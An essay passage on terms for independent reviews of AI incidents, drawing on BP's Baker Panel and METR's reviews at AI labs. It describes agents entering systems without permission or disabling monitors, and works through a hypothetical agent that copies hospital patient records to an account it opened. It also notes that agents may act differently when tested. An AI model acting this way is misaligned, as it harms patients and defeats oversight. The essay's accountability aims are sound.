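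The other worry is that companies would disclose less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and finds that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability because the two call for opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. One solution is to separate the channels for each. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, has powers to punish but also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

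Microsoft's case partly supports this worry. The company admitted its mistake to the review board in a voluntary interview, four months before it told the public. If it had expected plaintiffs to receive that admission, its lawyers might have advised it to say less. But the admission didn't help customers while it remained private, and Microsoft published the correction only under pressure.

Investigators can also compel a company to disclose information while giving it reasons to volunteer more. A subpoena sets the minimum it must hand over. If the company takes part as a party to the investigation, its engineers learn early what went wrong and can correct the investigators' technical errors, which gives it a reason to offer more. The ban on using the final report in damages suits reduces the legal risk of doing so. But the ban also burdens victims, who cannot show a jury the most expert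 account of what harmed them and have to pay their own experts to reconstruct it from the docket.

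## Terms that would make a commissioned review trustworthy

When no public investigator can compel a review of an AI incident, outsiders have only the rights the company grants them in the terms of engagement. A company under enough pressure may grant extensive rights, as the oil company BP did after an explosion at its Texas City refinery.

### BP and the Baker Panel

The explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The federal Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, began work promptly. In August, after two more serious incidents at the refinery, the board urged BP to commission an independent panel to examine how the company oversaw safety at its American refineries. BP could have refused, but it accepted the same day.

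The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, printed its charter in its report. BP paid for everything, and its chief executive appointed the 11 members and judged whether they had conflicts of interest. Former secretary of state James Baker led the panel, which included a union official who monitored refinery safety and a former member of the Chemical Safety Board. BP could not choose the questions, because the Chemical Safety Board had already specified the panel's subjects, along with the kinds of members it needed, a 12-month deadline and publication of the report. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and BP could comment on the report and point out factual errors but not edit it.

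The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and surveyed 7,451 workers, 72% of the workforce at BP's five American refineries. In January 2007 they published the full report. They had found serious weaknesses in process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) at all five refineries. BP had taken declining rates of personal injury from accidents such as slips and falls as a sign that this larger danger was under control.

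In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt thanked BP for funding the panel and called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible." Her agency had proposed the panel, so she was not a neutral judge, but the report's criticism of BP supports her assessment.

Under its charter, the panel had to leave the root causes of the Texas City explosion to the Chemical Safety Board and could not blame anyone for past events. BP withheld privileged documents, some emails and a few papers it considered sensitive, and the panel had no way to challenge the claims of privilege. The panel never met BP's board of directors, though it criticised them for not ensuring that managers had an effective safety system. It also could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately held back safety spending to save money.

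These gaps in the Baker Panel's charter did less harm than they would at an AI lab, because a public investigator, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, was examining the most important thing the charter left out, which was the cause of the disaster. The Board later concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP had caused it. If an AI developer copied the charter after an incident, there might be nobody else to investigate the cause.

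### What AI developers have accepted so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to some useful terms with outside reviewers. Others remain proposals.

| Term | Already used at an AI developer | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None binding; OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR case by case | A published list of events that start a review |
| Appointment and pay | The developer chooses; METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | An outside body chooses, and the developer pays a fixed fee in advance |
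| Scope | At Anthropic, METR may look beyond the dates of the incidents | Reviewers may add questions |
| Preservation | OpenAI kept its main model, encrypted | An outside custodian stores a copy |
| Access | Anthropic promised a METR team access similar to an employee's | Direct searches and reruns in every review |
| Confidentiality | Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR | Written protection against punishment |
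| Redaction | Anthropic agreed to narrow categories fixed in advance | A neutral lawyer settles disputes |
| Publication date | None made public | A date fixed at the start |
| Remedies | None made public; OpenAI's terms excluded its planned repairs | Outsiders test the repairs |

### Starting a review and choosing the reviewers

A company that decides case by case whether to call in outsiders can skip the incidents that would embarrass it most. It could prevent this by publishing in advance a list of events that trigger an outside review, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission or disabling a monitor. A broad list would take up scarce experts' time with trivial events. As a compromise, one outside reviewer could spend a few days on each case and publish her reasons whenever she decides against a full review.

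Someone also has to hold the company to its promise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer can withhold money without a new law. But it also has a stake in the findings, because it would avoid the payout if the policy excluded the cause. Insurers also have little influence so far because, according to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents sits unpriced in policies written for other purposes.

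They also suggest that insurers approve panels of AI specialists before any incident. A similar list could stop a company from shopping for a lenient reviewer. The Gujarat experiment reduced that danger partly through random assignment and central payment, but randomly assigned reviewers may lack the right skills. An outside body could instead list nine qualified teams, let the company strike out three, and choose among the rest by lottery. The company would pay a fixed sum before work began and, like BP, could not dismiss anyone.

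### Who may widen the scope

A fault at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, shows what a review with a narrow scope can miss. Relief valves there kept equipment from bursting under pressure, and thin metal disks protected the valves from corrosive fluids. When a disk failed, pressure could build up behind it and stop the valve from working. Consultants to the Baker Panel found the problem in March 2006. BP removed the disks within two days and began its own investigation.

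BP's investigators blamed a failure to recognise the hazard and to follow the procedure for replacing disks. The plant manager acknowledged that the findings touched on culture and behaviour, but wrote that it was "beyond the scope of this incident investigation" to propose action on them. The panel's consultants mostly agreed with BP on the facts, but they also asked why nobody at any level had understood the hazard, and traced the problem to failures of training, technical review and management.

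An AI inquiry with a similarly limited scope might explain why an agent misbehaved without examining why staff ignored an alert. But a review with no limits could run for years and examine employees who had nothing to do with the incident. The terms could let reviewers add a question when the evidence connects it to the incident, after giving the company a week to object. If the company still refused, the reviewers would publish the refusal.

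### Keeping the evidence and getting to it

Logs expire and developers retire models, sometimes for good reasons, so preservation has to begin before anyone knows what matters. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses that deploy agents keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request.

Along with the model's weights, a developer should save the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), the versions of the agent's tools, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to those tools. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about South African politics in unrelated conversations because somebody had changed its system prompt. Anyone who reran the same weights with the old prompt could have missed the problem.

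Storing all this costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Securing it costs more, because thieves would want a dangerous model and the logs may contain customers' private data. An outside custodian could store an encrypted copy while a second outsider held the key. Neither could use the model without the other, and the company could not destroy the only copy.

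Reviewers also need to search for evidence themselves, because a company can only hand over what it recognises as important. The consultants at Whiting noticed the trapped pressure while examining the refinery. They then read two years of operators' logs, which showed high pressure at seven of eight valves. Refinery staff had treated the disks as a problem of cost and reliability, so they would have had little reason to select those logs for a safety inquiry.

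When reviewers investigate an AI agent, direct access means they can write their own searches of the original logs and rerun the model. This puts trade secrets at risk and takes up engineers' time. To protect the secrets, reviewers could work on the company's premises, using machines that record every query and prevent copying. Reviewers would also need enough computing power. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues process 40 million tokens a minute on their first visit and 400 million on their third.

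Reviewers need not repeat all the work of the company's contractors. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely on a safety audit that BP had already agreed to in a settlement with the federal workplace safety regulator. The panel accepted, on condition that the auditor had unrestricted access and that the panel's own consultants could watch and do extra work. Reviewers at an AI lab could use a cybersecurity firm's findings on similar terms.

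### Testing whether the records are complete

Even reviewers with direct access may be searching an incomplete set of logs. They can repeat the test that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI, looking for randomly sampled events in the company's records. If those records omit a share p of all events, the chance that every one of n sampled events appears anyway is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 events and a 3% gap:

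0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

A company missing 3% of events would therefore pass only about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, if all n events appear, the missing share is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding all of 100 events puts the limit at about 3%, and finding all of 300 puts it at about 1%. If one of the 100 events is missing, the limit rises to about 4.7%, and if four are missing, it rises to about 9%.

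The calculation is valid only if the company did not filter the source of the sample. A company that deleted a day's activity from both the source and its own records would always pass the check. Wijk and colleagues drew their samples from a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI had supplied. Of its roughly 20 million entries, they worked directly with the about 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix, and checked the others with an OpenAI researcher. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed messages, but Hugging Face's server logs would have been a useful second source because OpenAI did not control them.

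A small missing share can also be a large number of items, since 3% of the 70,000 messages and files on that board would be 2,100. Someone who deleted only the 20 most damaging items would pass a test of 100 items about 97% of the time. The test can detect large gaps, like the one in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, but would usually miss the deletion of a few chosen items. Reviewers should therefore check every event of the most serious kinds, such as each use of a stolen password, against the victim's own logs.

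### Letting staff speak

Confidentiality agreements can keep employees from telling reviewers what they know. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for METR, gives staff a reason to want written permission to talk. A company will worry that releasing staff from confidentiality altogether would let its secrets spread. It could instead permit them to discuss a specific incident with named reviewers, require the reviewers to keep trade secrets, and promise not to punish anyone for what they tell the reviewers.

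The Baker Panel's staff interviewed BP's hourly workers with no representative of BP or the union in the room, promised not to tell BP what they said, and offered them anonymity. The refineries' senior managers had a company lawyer present in their interviews. The panel thought both groups were generally candid, though it had no sure way of knowing.

It also surveyed workers anonymously, and to protect them it reported no results for groups of fewer than 15. Following that rule at an AI lab would mean combining the results of some teams, which could hide a problem in one of them. Reviewers also cannot question anonymous respondents, but a survey can show whether people are afraid to raise concerns.

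### Redactions and the date of publication

Reviewers who insist on publishing everything they see may be shown less. BP gave up control of the report's text but withheld some documents from the panel, while OpenAI gave its reviewers unredacted transcripts but kept a broad right to redact.

As a compromise, the terms could allow redactions only on stated grounds. These could include personal data, working attack methods, other companies' secrets and details of how the developer built the model, but not embarrassment to the developer. The reviewers would label each redaction with its ground, and a neutral lawyer would settle disputes within a week. A regulator could receive the unredacted report in confidence.

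Without a fixed publication date, a company can delay a report until people lose interest. But a rigid deadline can force reviewers to name a cause before they have tested it. The Baker Panel was supposed to make its best efforts to finish in 12 months and took almost 15. Reviewers could publish a timeline of events early and their conclusions later, as a public investigator does. Setting a date for each would avoid both problems, provided that only the reviewers could postpone the second date, and only once.

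The company's own checks need not take long. Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI their last major revision on 19 August and received its final edits by the evening of 24 August. Investigators should report urgent dangers without waiting for any deadline, as the consultants at Whiting did when they immediately told the refinery's managers about the disks.

### Checking the repairs

BP often identified dangers and then failed to remove them. In 1998, under its previous owner, the Whiting refinery proposed replacing the valves and eliminating the disks, but it dropped the project, apparently because of budget and schedule. After BP took over, the refinery let the responsible engineer go and did not reassign the work.

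The Baker Panel therefore asked BP's directors to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports. BP said on the day the panel's report came out that it would carry out the recommendations, according to Reliable Plant, a trade publication. Such a promise is easy to make under press attention, and the monitor was meant to check whether BP kept it in the following years.

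Five years is too long for an AI model that its developer may replace within months. Outsiders could instead recreate the incident with the repaired system after six months, and again with its successor. This would take more of the developer's time and money. A developer that knew the exact test could also train its model to pass, so the testers should keep some versions of the test secret.

### A legal inquiry and a factual one, side by side

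A company that expects lawsuits will want private legal advice, and reviewers have no good reason to prevent that. Companies have used dual-track investigations, which separate legal advice from fact-finding, to keep their lawyers' work out of court. The same separation can help get a factual report published.

The company would hire a law firm for privileged advice on liability and a separate team to write a factual report for publication, each under its own engagement letter. The factual team could share its findings with the lawyers but could not receive their legal advice. If the company kept the two inquiries separate in practice, publishing the factual report should reveal no privileged communication.

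BP came close to this when it gave the Baker Panel information from its own accident investigation but withheld privileged material. However, BP's lawyers interviewed more than 60 employees to find the documents the panel had requested, and the panel could not check what the lawyers withheld as privileged. In American lawsuits, parties that withhold privileged documents normally have to provide a privilege log describing them, with details such as the date, author and general subject. A factual team should receive one too. If the log listed 40 messages between engineers, with no lawyer among them, the team would know what to challenge.

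Separate inquiries cost more, and witnesses may face two interviews. Their statements to the factual team could also end up in court, so the company's lawyers will want to prepare them, and their answers may be rehearsed as a result. The factual team could interview people first and ask about events rather than legal fault, and witnesses could still bring their own lawyers.

The company should also agree not to publicise its lawyers' conclusions without publishing the basis for them. Otherwise it could answer an unwelcome factual report by announcing that its lawyers had found no wrongdoing.

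### One incident from the first day to publication

Suppose a developer's AI agent manages data storage for a group of hospitals. The hospitals discover that the agent has been copying patient records to an outside account it opened.

This event is on the developer's list of triggers. On the first day, the developer disconnects the agent, stops the automatic deletion of logs, and sends the custodian an encrypted copy of the model, its prompt and its scaffolding. It also hires a law firm under a separate letter. By the fifth day, the reviewers have been chosen by lottery, and the developer has paid their fee and published the terms. The review covers the agent's instructions, its conduct since the first copying in March, and the developer's safeguards during that period.

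On day 10 the developer supplies 6,000 transcripts. The reviewers draw 100 file transfers at random from the logs of the hospitals' cloud provider, which the developer has never held, and find 96 of them in the transcripts, so up to about 9% of the transfers could be missing. The developer searches again and finds 400 transcripts that it had filed under another product's name. The reviewers draw a fresh 100, because the developer has seen the first sample, and find all of them in the transcripts. They then check every transfer of patient records individually.

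Next they rerun the model 100 times from just before the first transfer, and it copies the records in 62 of the reruns. When they add an instruction to keep all data inside the hospitals' own accounts, it copies them in 8. Vague instructions were part of the cause, but the model is also flawed because it sometimes fails to follow a clear instruction.

An engineer then tells the reviewers that her team switched off an alert for outside transfers in January because it kept giving false alarms. January is outside the review's scope, so the reviewers notify the developer that they are adding the decision to it. The developer's managers object, then give way when they realise the report would record a refusal. The law firm interviews the same engineer about the hospitals' possible claims. The reviewers never see the firm's notes, but they obtain the January messages because those are ordinary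 business records.

On day 30, the investigators publish a timeline without naming a cause. The developer receives the draft report on day 75 and asks for ten cuts. Seven fit the agreed grounds, including the removal of patients' names and of details showing how to bypass the storage system's permissions. The neutral lawyer rejects the other three because they would hide a manager's approval for switching off the alert.

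The report comes out on day 90. The reviewers conclude that the alert would probably have stopped the first transfer. They could not establish whether the manager had read a warning about switching the alert off, because he had left the company and declined an interview.

Six months later, outside testers run the repaired agent through 300 versions of the incident, and it never copies the records. By the 3/n rule, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in such tests is below 1%. The rate could still be higher in a real hospital if the agent can tell when it is being tested.
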